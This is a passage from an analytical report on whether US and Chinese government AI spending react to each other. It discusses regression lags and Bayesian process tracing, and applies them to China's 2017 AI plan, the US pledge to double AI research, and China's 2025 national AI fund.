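The American fiscal year starts in October and the Chinese one in January. America's fiscal 2024 therefore began nine months after China's fiscal 2023, while China's fiscal 2024 began fifteen months after America's fiscal 2023. A regression with a lag of one fiscal year in both equations would therefore give China two-thirds longer to respond than America.

Nine months is too short a lag for the ordinary American budget process, since the first budget that agencies prepare after a Chinese announcement may not take effect until nearly two years later. Using a two-year lag removes one more observation and again raises the threshold to 0.67. Congress can act faster by adding money itself, so the right lag may vary by decision.

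If a researcher tries lags of one, two and three years in both directions, and the six tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 26%. Choosing the lag in advance, based on what officials say about their budget calendars, would avoid this.

### What each government may be reacting to

Washington can respond only to what it believes about Chinese spending, and that belief can change even when the spending doesn't. Acharya and Arnold's December 2019 estimate was well below the figure Jamieson gave in July 2018, so a series measuring how much Americans believed China was spending might have fallen between those dates even if actual spending was rising.

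Political scientists faced the same difficulty in the Cold War. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, Ostrom and Marra (1986) asked why statistical studies had cast doubt on whether American defence budgets responded to Soviet ones, when American officials routinely justified increases by pointing to Soviet increases. They resolved this conflict with a model that followed the American budget through several steps of policymaking and included a new estimate of Soviet spending.

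Something similar for AI would need a yearly record of what officials thought China was spending. One possible source is congressional testimony, from which someone could record every figure witnesses gave for Chinese spending. The number of witnesses at AI-related hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and industry's share of them rose from 13% to 37%. But some witnesses have an interest in large figures. Transformer reports that technology companies have used the story of a race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. Officials may also have believed classified estimates rather than the testimony.

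The belief that China is racing to build advanced AI can affect US policy even if China is not racing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most mental work as well as people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, the still more capable AI that might follow. If they are right and Congress funded such a programme, the US would be responding to a perceived race that would not appear in an accurate series of Chinese spending.

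Beijing may not care much about American federal spending on AI. Private American investment in AI is dozens of times larger than federal awards, and OpenAI's products are much easier to notice than an increase in medical research grants. If private investment doubled while federal spending stayed flat, and Beijing spent more in response, a test using the two government budgets would find no Chinese reaction. If federal and private spending both rose, the same test could attribute Beijing's increase to the federal budget when private investment had caused it.

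Adding private investment to the equation would help, but it would use up another degree of freedom. It would also complicate the definition of a reciprocal buildup. A government that spends more because the other country's companies do is reacting to its rival, but the buildup is reciprocal between the two states only if the other government responds in turn.

A response also does not have to involve spending. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which costs the federal budget very little. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have adapted with models that need less computing power, hardware that complies with the export rules, and better software. These adaptations are a reaction to US policy, but they could lower Chinese spending on computing.

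### The case for independent trajectories

People who doubt that the two countries are racing often point out that they want different things from AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a Chinese approach, supported by state initiatives such as "AI+", in which industry-specific models bring economic benefits sooner than the most advanced models would. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* also describes Chinese AI companies as closely tied to the demands of the wider economy. If Beijing funds AI mainly to make factories more productive, it has reason to do so whatever Washington spends.

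This is plausible, but different aims don't prove that the budgets are independent. A government that can't match its rival's best models might choose to compete in other areas. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development partly to constraints on the industry. American chip controls are one such constraint, so the difference between the two strategies could be partly a reaction.

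*A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites a classified RAND study, completed in 1973, which found that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other intermittently and slowly. A Pentagon history finished in 1981 found that the two sides neither imitated each other nor responded quickly. Interviews with Soviet officials after the Cold War suggested that the main cause of the Soviet buildup was a powerful commission trying to keep weapons production stable. China kept a small nuclear force for decades while both superpowers had far larger ones.

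Costlow and colleagues argue against the view that an American nuclear buildup would provoke China and Russia, but they accept that states react to one another to some extent. The studies they cite found slow and selective reactions, the kind that twelve yearly totals would be most likely to miss.

Karaca's (2026) master's thesis, *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, uses spending data directly. It sets out four conditions for an arms race and finds that the two countries meet three but not the fourth, because their military budgets do not both show a sudden and continuous increase. But total military spending is very insensitive to changes in AI spending. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, who also rejects the idea of a spending race, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget, so doubling its AI spending would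 raise the total budget by about 1%.

In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre mainly objects that military AI competition doesn't meet the traditional definition of an arms race. He may well be right, but a reciprocal buildup could still exist on a scale too small to be called an arms race.

The opposite view has no better statistical support. An article in China-US Focus says that when one side deploys new military AI, the other often feels pressure to devote equal or greater resources to catching up. This is a clear prediction about spending, but nobody has shown that it holds.

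A null result would be only weak evidence that the budgets are independent. Suppose someone thinks independence and a moderately strong reaction, with a partial correlation of 0.5, are equally likely. With eleven perfect observations, the test would give a null result 95% of the time if the budgets were independent and 69% of the time if the reaction existed. A null result should then raise the probability of independence from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.69), or 58%. With the measurement error in the earlier example, it would rise to only about 51%. Even if the estimated partial correlation were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.63 to 0.63.

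Without a usable test, the claim of a reciprocal buildup needs other evidence just as much as the claim of independence does. A positive result from the same data would also be suspect, since it could reflect both countries reacting to ChatGPT or spending estimates inflated by alarm.

### Data that would help

Grant records are probably the best starting point. The two national science foundations award grants every year, and a researcher could apply one definition of AI to the text of old and new grants in both countries. Twenty yearly values would lower the threshold from 0.63 to 0.47 and raise the chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 to about 57%. But scientists propose the projects, so a rise in AI grants may reflect what researchers wanted to study rather than what either government decided.

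Procurement notices are closer to government decisions, and they have dates. CSET's 2,857 Chinese military award notices would give 20 consecutive months from May 2023, and American contract records would allow a matching monthly series. That is as many observations as two decades of yearly grants, but they cover less than two years. Governments make most large budget decisions once a year, so monthly figures would mainly show when officials signed contracts. Quarterly spending figures have the same weakness, because twelve years would give 48 values but only twelve American budgets. Monthly or quarterly data would be more useful for studying a sudden event, such as new export controls, because they could show whether Chinese purchases changed soon afterward.

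Guidance fund data would be much more useful if they listed each investment with its date, the share that came from government budgets, and the level of government that made the decision. A researcher could then distinguish a central fund's decision from a poor city's attempt to attract jobs. Beraja and colleagues must have much of this information, though probably not the date a government approved the money.

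Provincial data offer the most observations. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) uses 3,231 AI policies that Chinese provincial governments issued from 2011 to 2020. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) finds 1,343 regional policies from 2016 to 2022 in a legal database. Both studies use the policies to help explain what companies do. Neither measures spending, but they show that researchers can track local AI support by province and year. Data on 31 provinces over ten years would give 310 observations.

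American spending in a given year is the same for every province, so a regression on it using those 310 observations would still have only ten American values. The extra observations help only if some provinces are more exposed to American actions than others. For instance, a researcher could compare provinces whose companies lost access to American chips with provinces whose companies never used them. If support for AI rose more in the first group after the export controls, and the two groups had followed similar trends before, a shock such as ChatGPT would be a less likely explanation.

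Even then, the result could depend on the method. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, in *Determining military expenditures*, studied arms-race effects across many countries from 1988 to 2003 and got different results depending on whether they compared countries with one another or followed each country over time. A test for a reaction to the United States should follow each province over time, because a rich province may always spend more on AI than a poor one for unrelated reasons.

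## Process tracing of individual spending decisions

Yearly totals are too few and too uncertain to show whether the two governments react to each other, but a researcher can also examine individual spending decisions and ask why officials made them. Political scientists call this process tracing. *Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett 2014) describes it as a systematic way of using evidence from inside one case to judge between rival explanations of it. The evidence can be a date, a draft, a memo or the account the money came from. A regression needs many similar observations, but in process tracing one document can outweigh a hundred others if it would be expected under only one of the explanations.

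### How the tests work

Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing does little to prove it. A man accused of a burglary in Leeds can only be guilty if he was in Leeds that night, but so were several hundred thousand other people. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing does little to weaken it. Stolen jewellery in the man's flat would be strong evidence against him, but its absence wouldn't clear him, since he could have sold it. Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly favours one explanation without confirming or eliminating any. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, which rarely happens in social science.

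Bennett used to describe passing a hoop test as necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient. He withdrew those terms because no evidence makes an explanation certain or impossible. Some records remain unavailable, measurements contain errors, and another explanation may fit better. Mahoney (2012), citing Van Evera (1997), adds that a hoop or smoking-gun test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test if there is considerable doubt about it.

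Bayes' theorem turns these ideas into arithmetic. Let p be the probability of a claim before anyone looks at the evidence, a the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and b the probability of finding it if the rival explanation is true. If the evidence turns up, the probability of the claim becomes

pa/(pa + (1 − p)b)

If it doesn't turn up, 1 − a and 1 − b replace a and b. The table starts from p = 0.5, so the claim and its rival are equally likely at first.

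| Test | a | b | Probability of the claim if found | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.475/(0.475 + 0.3) = 0.61 | 0.025/(0.025 + 0.2) = 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.15/(0.15 + 0.01) = 0.94 | 0.35/(0.35 + 0.49) = 0.42 |

The ratio a/b determines how much finding the evidence should change confidence in the claim. It is about 1.6 for this hoop test and 15 for this smoking gun. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't help choose between the claim and its rival, however well it fits the claim. If the ratio is below 1, even evidence that fits the claim counts against it, because it fits the rival better.

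Weak findings can add up if they are independent. Four such findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 5 and raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.84. Two newspaper reports that quote the same official count as one finding because they share a source.

Claims about AI spending also have to specify what the government was reacting to, because only a reaction to the rival government's spending would count towards Richardson's reaction coefficient.

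### China's 2017 AI plan

China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Its best-known goal was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many people trace the plan to AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that beat the best human players of Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Two White House reports on AI, published in October 2016, may also have prompted it. The domestic explanation is that Chinese officials were already planning for AI and would have produced a similar plan without either prompt.

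If AlphaGo or the American reports started the process, Chinese planning should begin after them. If they only sped it up or made it more ambitious, planning should begin before them and become faster or more ambitious afterward. If the causes were domestic, the drafters should justify the plan mainly by citing domestic problems, and some Chinese institution should have had its own reasons to want a plan.

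| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | State Council issues guidelines on "Internet Plus", the use of the internet across the economy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 |
| May 2016 | Three-year "Internet Plus" AI plan is in circulation |
| By 1 September 2016 | Science ministry has commissioned an AI strategy to 2030 |
| October 2016 | White House publishes its AI reports |
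| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie of China |
| 20 July 2017 | State Council issues the AI development plan |
| 15 November 2017 | Officials launch the plan and its advisory committee |

The American reports came too late to prompt the drafting of China's AI strategy. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes a meeting on 1 September 2016 to found an expert committee for what it calls AI Project 2.0. By then the science ministry had asked the Chinese Academy of Engineering to draft a strategy for leading AI development in 2030. The drafters could still have borrowed from the American reports over the next nine months. A researcher could look for borrowed passages in DigiChina's translation, but some overlap is likely whenever two governments write about the same technology.

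Ke Jie's defeat came later still. Drafting of the plan had begun almost nine months before his match, although the plan came out less than two months after he resigned his last game, as the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee notes in an extract published by Asia Society.

The match against Lee Sedol passes the timing test, since it took place about six months before the September meeting. But official interest in AI predates the match. A copy of the three-year AI plan is dated 23 May 2016, only two months after the match, and its opening lines present the plan as carrying out the State Council's 2015 guidelines. The plan already called for computing clusters for deep learning and an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan by 2018.

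The 2017 plan was more ambitious than the 2016 one. In 2016 officials wanted China's AI technology and industry as a whole to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2018 and to lead in some applications. In 2017 they wanted China to be the main centre of innovation by 2030. The higher goal would make sense if AlphaGo had convinced officials that AI was more important, but also if they were simply planning 13 years ahead instead of two. The difference is therefore only weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan.

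The most direct evidence that AlphaGo mattered comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. They told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. An article on the website of CNAS (2017) makes a stronger claim, citing the same two professors as saying that the games galvanised Chinese politicians to invest. If we assume such testimony has a 50% chance of appearing if AlphaGo mattered and a 20% chance if it didn't, because advisers also tend to favour memorable explanations, it raises the probability that AlphaGo mattered from 0.5 to 0.71. Counting the two articles as separate findings would wrongly raise it to 0.86, because both rely on the same two professors.

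One of the scientists closest to the plan put more weight on domestic needs. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) set out many of the ideas that the State Council later adopted, and Pan went on to head the plan's advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Pan mentions AlphaGo's victory and the 140 or so AI start-ups that American technology companies and others had bought since 2011. But he explains why China should act by pointing to urbanisation, medicine, manufacturing, pollution and the more than 330 Chinese cities then trying to become "intelligent". He cites no American government document on AI policy or spending.

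The science ministry also had its own reasons to want an AI plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argue that the ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. The plan called for a new office inside the ministry to promote it. This fits well with the ministry having commissioned the strategy. Rogier Creemers adds that the document reads more like a long wish list than a moonshot, with some passages included only to satisfy other agencies. A long list of unrelated goals is much more likely if many agencies helped write the plan than if leaders were responding to one foreign event, though it is possible under any explanation.

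AlphaGo therefore probably added urgency to planning that was already under way. The American reports may have influenced the plan's wording but did not start the work. No evidence connects the plan to how much the US government was spending, and AlphaGo came from a company. If AlphaGo also made American officials keener on AI, it was a common shock to both countries.

The money that followed is harder to trace. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) observes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set targets, and that the bureaucracy began to act afterwards. The clearest new government money is the AI Megaproject's 870 million yuan, because officials launched that project to carry out the plan. The link is weaker for local funds. Tianjin announced 100 billion yuan of AI funds ten months after the plan came out, but cities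 had been setting up guidance funds for years, and Tianjin might have set up a technology fund anyway. AI grants from the science foundation had also been growing since at least 2014, before AlphaGo's high-profile matches. Only about $130 million over several years can therefore be linked to the plan with much confidence.

### The American promise to double AI research

In 2020, the Trump administration promised to double spending on non-defence AI and quantum research by fiscal 2022. A year later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, urged far larger increases over the next five years. Both the promise and the recommendation are usually described as part of an American response to China.

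There are at least two other explanations. The administration may have wanted to fund a promising technology that companies and scientists were asking it to fund, or it may have wanted credit for research that agencies were already doing. If China was the reason, budget papers should connect the amount requested to some estimate of the Chinese effort, and the increases should last as long as the concern about China did. If lobbying was the reason, the companies that stood to gain should have asked for money beforehand. If the administration mostly wanted credit for existing research, much of the growth should come from changes in what agencies count as AI.

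The timing fits a reaction to China and the other explanations equally well. The promise came more than two years after the Chinese plan and about 18 months after General Jamieson's $70 billion forecast, but interest in AI was also growing among American companies and scientists over the same years.

Federal News Network covered the September 2019 event at which Michael Kratsios of the White House presented NITRD's first AI figures, which came to nearly $1 billion. According to its article, Kratsios said the figures would help the government plan for the long term and find opportunities to invest. An Nvidia executive said a billion dollars was "not nearly enough", and a policy director at Intel wanted a "moonshot". The article doesn't mention China. It shows that two companies with a stake in the outcome, since both sell AI chips, were asking for more money a few months before the promise.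 One news story can't show what officials were saying in private.

Acharya and Arnold's December 2019 estimate of Chinese spending also created a small natural experiment, because it was far below Jamieson's figure. If the White House had been trying to match the level of Chinese spending, the lower estimate would have been a reason to ask for less. The White House still promised to double AI funding. However, the budget was nearly finished when the estimate came out, and officials with access to classified estimates may have ignored one from a think tank.

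Agencies reported $1,728.2 million of enacted non-defence AI funding for fiscal 2022. That was 78% more than the 2020 request, 55% more than Congress had enacted for 2020, and 21% more than the final figure for 2020. All three increases fall short of the promised doubling, though the promise also covered quantum research, which these figures exclude except where it overlaps with AI. NITRD's final total for 2022, which includes defence, was 14% higher than the enacted total. If the non-defence part rose in proportion, it reached almost $2 billion, slightly more than double the 2020 request. So the promise may eventually have been met, partly because the health agency counted more and more of its research as AI. The presentation explanation predicts this kind of growth.

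The commission's proposal is easier to test, because the increases it wanted were too large for differences in definition to obscure. Final figures for non-defence AI research grew by 77% between fiscal 2021 and 2024, including the effect of the relabelling. For fiscal 2026 the President requested about $2.2 billion, a third less than the 2025 estimate. Congress later protected the overall budgets of the main civilian research agencies, rather than their AI funding specifically, and the likely total for AI is still far below what the commission wanted.

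Suppose spending had a 70% chance of at least tripling by 2026 if fear of China was driving the civilian research budget, and a 20% chance otherwise. It didn't triple, which would lower the probability that fear of China was driving the budget from 50% to 27%. This tests only for a strong reaction in civilian research. Congress may have preferred to respond in other ways, such as subsidizing chip factories, and a modest reaction in 2020 would have barely changed these totals.

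### China's national AI fund

In January 2025 China set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund. In the same month President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private project led by OpenAI to build AI data centres in the United States, and news appeared of a 1-trillion-yuan plan by the state-owned Bank of China to finance the AI industry. The timing does not by itself show that any of these decisions was a response to another.

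The fund's capital is 60 billion yuan, although 600 billion also appears in print. The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm* cites company registration data showing a registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan, and Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, quote a senior official who gives 60 billion. The larger figure is probably a translation error, since Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million and the news site Huanqiu gives the capital as 600.6 of those units. A fund of 600 billion yuan would also have been larger than the chip fund that financed it.

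The chip fund's size has been misreported in a similar way. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) puts its third phase at 344 billion yuan, while Maginative's *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy* gives 47.5 billion yuan. The second figure is almost certainly the dollar amount labeled as yuan, since a fund of 47.5 billion yuan could not have invested 60 billion yuan.

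Stargate is unlikely to have prompted the AI fund, because the fund came first. Chinese authorities approved it on 17 January 2025, and Global Trade Alert gives the same date for its incorporation. Trump announced Stargate after taking office on 20 January, the day Global Times reported the fund. Beijing could have been reacting to Stargate in advance, but only if it had learned of the plan early enough to arrange the money.

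According to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, the third phase of the chip fund supplied the full 60 billion yuan. The remaining 0.06 billion is presumably the manager's own stake. The Finance Ministry, six large state banks and other state investors had set up that phase in May 2024, eight months before Stargate.

American export controls are a more plausible cause. The trade news site Verdict linked the AI fund to tighter American controls on advanced chips and new additions to the US trade blacklist. Global Times pointed to a rule on AI chip exports that the White House had released the week before. China's foreign ministry criticised that rule on 14 January, three days before the fund's approval, which is too little time to arrange a 60-billion-yuan partnership. But Washington had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022, so the fund could have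 been a response to the earlier rules.

The AI fund was financed through the government's chip fund, which supports the export-control explanation. A government worried about losing access to foreign chips might well finance AI this way, although the chip fund was also a convenient source of 60 billion yuan. If this choice was twice as likely under the export-control explanation as under a purely domestic one, it raises the probability of the export-control explanation from 0.5 to 0.67. A 2024 document in which the finance or industry ministry tied the AI fund to the controls would be smoking-gun evidence, but no such document is public.

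The dates are also consistent with an earlier Chinese reaction to American *spending*. Congress approved large subsidies for American chip factories in 2022, and the third phase of China's chip fund came two years later. Verdict mentions that in January 2025 China was planning an inquiry into American chip subsidies, so Beijing was clearly paying attention to them. But complaints about subsidies are common in trade disputes, and China had set up two earlier phases of the chip fund before those American subsidies existed. The 2024 decision to raise 344 billion yuan for chips is the one most worth tracing, because by January 2025 officials were mainly deciding how to divide the money.

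We conclude that the AI fund was not a response to Stargate. Export controls may well have contributed to it, and any reaction to US government spending could only have come through the earlier decision on chips.

It is less clear whether Bank of China's plan was a response to Stargate. TechPowerUp (2025) presented it on 26 January as China's way of staying close behind Stargate. Bank of China's *Corporate Social Responsibility Report* lists the plan among the bank's work for 2024, which would put it before Stargate. This is not conclusive, because companies write such reports the following spring and may include an event from January. Still, the bank is unlikely to have designed a five-year financing plan in a few days.

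The bank's later pledge to biomedicine is more informative. In May 2026 it promised the industry at least 1 trillion yuan over five years, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). No US equivalent of Stargate in medicine had prompted that pledge. A trillion yuan over five years appears to be the bank's standard offer to an industry that Beijing favours. Most of the money in both plans is likely to be ordinary lending that customers will repay.

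### Why dates need checking

Foreign media may report a Chinese spending plan long after officials first announced parts of it. On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported a five-year, 2-trillion-yuan Chinese plan for data centres. Trivium China pointed out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that Chinese officials had given the same investment figure in January 2025, when three agencies issued guidelines on data infrastructure. A researcher who dated the plan to June 2026 could explain it as a response to the $760 billion that large American cloud companies were expected to invest that year. That explanation fails because the figure dates from January 2025. The requirement that 80% of the chips be Chinese may have been new in 2026, so different parts of one plan may need different dates.

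Academic papers can mislead in the same way. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) finds that the lag between American and Chinese AI research topics disappeared in 2018, and suggests that China may now be on an independent trajectory. This is useful evidence about what scientists study, but the paper dates the industrial plan Made in China 2025 to 2018, although the government published it in 2015. A researcher who relied on that date would place an important Chinese decision after AlphaGo instead of before it.

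### Rhetoric as evidence

American officials often mention China when they ask for money for AI, but this does not show that China is why they want it. They would mention China whatever their real reason, because it is the argument most likely to persuade Congress.

Suppose a request for a large AI programme has a 95% chance of mentioning China if China is the real reason for it and a 90% chance if it isn't. A mention would raise the probability that the programme is a reaction to China from 50% to only 51%. The absence of a mention would be more informative, lowering the probability to 33%. Thousands of speeches about China would not help much either, because speechwriters copy one another and the speeches are therefore not independent evidence.

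Commentators have their own reasons to describe events as a race. CFR's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* calls the match against Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and uses the comparison to argue that Washington should worry about China's strategy. The comparison may be apt, but it spread so widely on so little testimony partly because it was useful to people who wanted Washington to spend more.

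Chinese statements have different biases. The experts Ma and Tan consulted about the AI fund spoke of intensifying international competition, while an economist quoted in Global Times talked about upgrading Chinese manufacturing. Officials have a reason to stress domestic goals if they fear new American sanctions, and to stress the American threat if they want funds from Beijing. It is hard to know which motive matters more in a given statement.

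This objection is weaker against some statements than others. A private memo is better evidence than a speech, and a memo from before a decision is better than an explanation given afterwards. A specific claim, such as that an agency needs another $200 million because a Chinese laboratory has bought a certain computer, is better than a general remark about leadership. The best evidence is a statement against the speaker's interest. If an agency had told Congress that it could manage with less because estimates of Chinese spending had fallen, a genuine reaction would be almost the only explanation. Bennett (2015), in *Process tracing*, includes correcting for biased evidence among the method's standards. Actions help with this because an official has to give something up to move money from another programme, but not to mention China.

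### Closed archives and chosen cases

Chinese leaders deliberate in private, so the best evidence about their decisions is usually unavailable. The smoking gun described earlier had a probability of 0.3 under the claim and 0.02 under its rival. If only one in ten such documents becomes public, the probabilities of seeing one fall to 0.03 and 0.002. Seeing one would still raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.94, as it would without the secrecy, but not seeing one would lower it only to 0.49. The lack of a Chinese memo about American spending is therefore very weak evidence that Chinese leaders ignore that spending.

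That calculation assumes that documents are released at random, but governments choose which ones to release. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a translated lecture that the computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave to China's top legislators, and a rare record of what leaders hear. It can show which ideas were in circulation, but the lecture came more than a year after the AI plan, and one suitable for publication may differ from a confidential briefing. Selective release is less of a problem for company registries and fund accounts. The strongest evidence about the AI fund was its registration date and the source of its capital, and neither required knowing what was said in a meeting.

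American records are more open than Chinese ones. Researchers can read budget requests and hearing transcripts, but agencies' early drafts and classified estimates of China usually stay closed for years. A fair comparison would use the same kinds of evidence for both countries. Otherwise, the United States could appear more reactive simply because more of its officials' arguments are public.

AlphaGo, the doubling promise and Stargate are famous because people already use them to tell stories about rivalry. Decisions that nobody connected with the rival, such as a routine renewal of a university grant programme, rarely attract this sort of study. The well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often governments react, even if the findings about each case are right. A better procedure would be to list every AI spending decision above a certain size in both countries, draw a sample,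 and write down the expected evidence before looking for it.

Bennett reports that some methodologists object to putting numbers on such judgments because they worry it gives a false sense of precision. In 2014 he knew of no full-scale study that had done so. The probabilities used here are also guesses, but stating them lets a critic change them. Someone who began with a 20% belief in a claim would move to 79% after finding the smoking gun in the table, and someone who began at 80% would move to 98%, so strong evidence brings people closer together. With the hoop test, they would end up at 28% and 86%, still far apart. Bennett also mentions a study in which a panel of trained researchers estimated the probabilities, which at least shows how far reasonable people differ.

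A deeper limitation is that the formula treats the claim and its rival as mutually exclusive. In Bennett's example, an allergy, a cold and bright light can all help to cause the same sneeze. Similarly, evidence that the science ministry wanted more influence doesn't reduce the chance that AlphaGo also contributed to the 2017 plan, since an ambitious ministry might be the first to make use of a shock. In such cases, it is better to ask whether officials would have made the same decision, at the same time and on the same scale, without the foreign event.

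### What process tracing can't measure

Process tracing can show that a rival's action led to state spending, but it can't show how much spending the action caused without a record of what officials would otherwise have spent. Suppose a Chinese memo proved that export controls led to the 60 billion yuan AI fund. Officials might already have been planning a fund of 50 billion yuan and added 10 billion in response, or they might have been planning no fund at all. The causal claim is true in both cases, but the reaction is six times larger in the second.

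A finding about one spending decision does not give a reaction coefficient. To estimate the coefficient, a researcher would have to know how much the rival's spending had changed and how much of the response was due to that change, and then assume that the government would respond in the same proportion next time. That assumption may fail, because a government that reacts strongly to one surprise may ignore later ones.

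China's 60 billion yuan AI fund may not have increased the country's total state investment in technology. The money came from a chip fund that already had its 344 billion yuan. If that money would otherwise have gone to chip factories, the total did not change, but a series limited to AI would still show an increase of 60 billion yuan.
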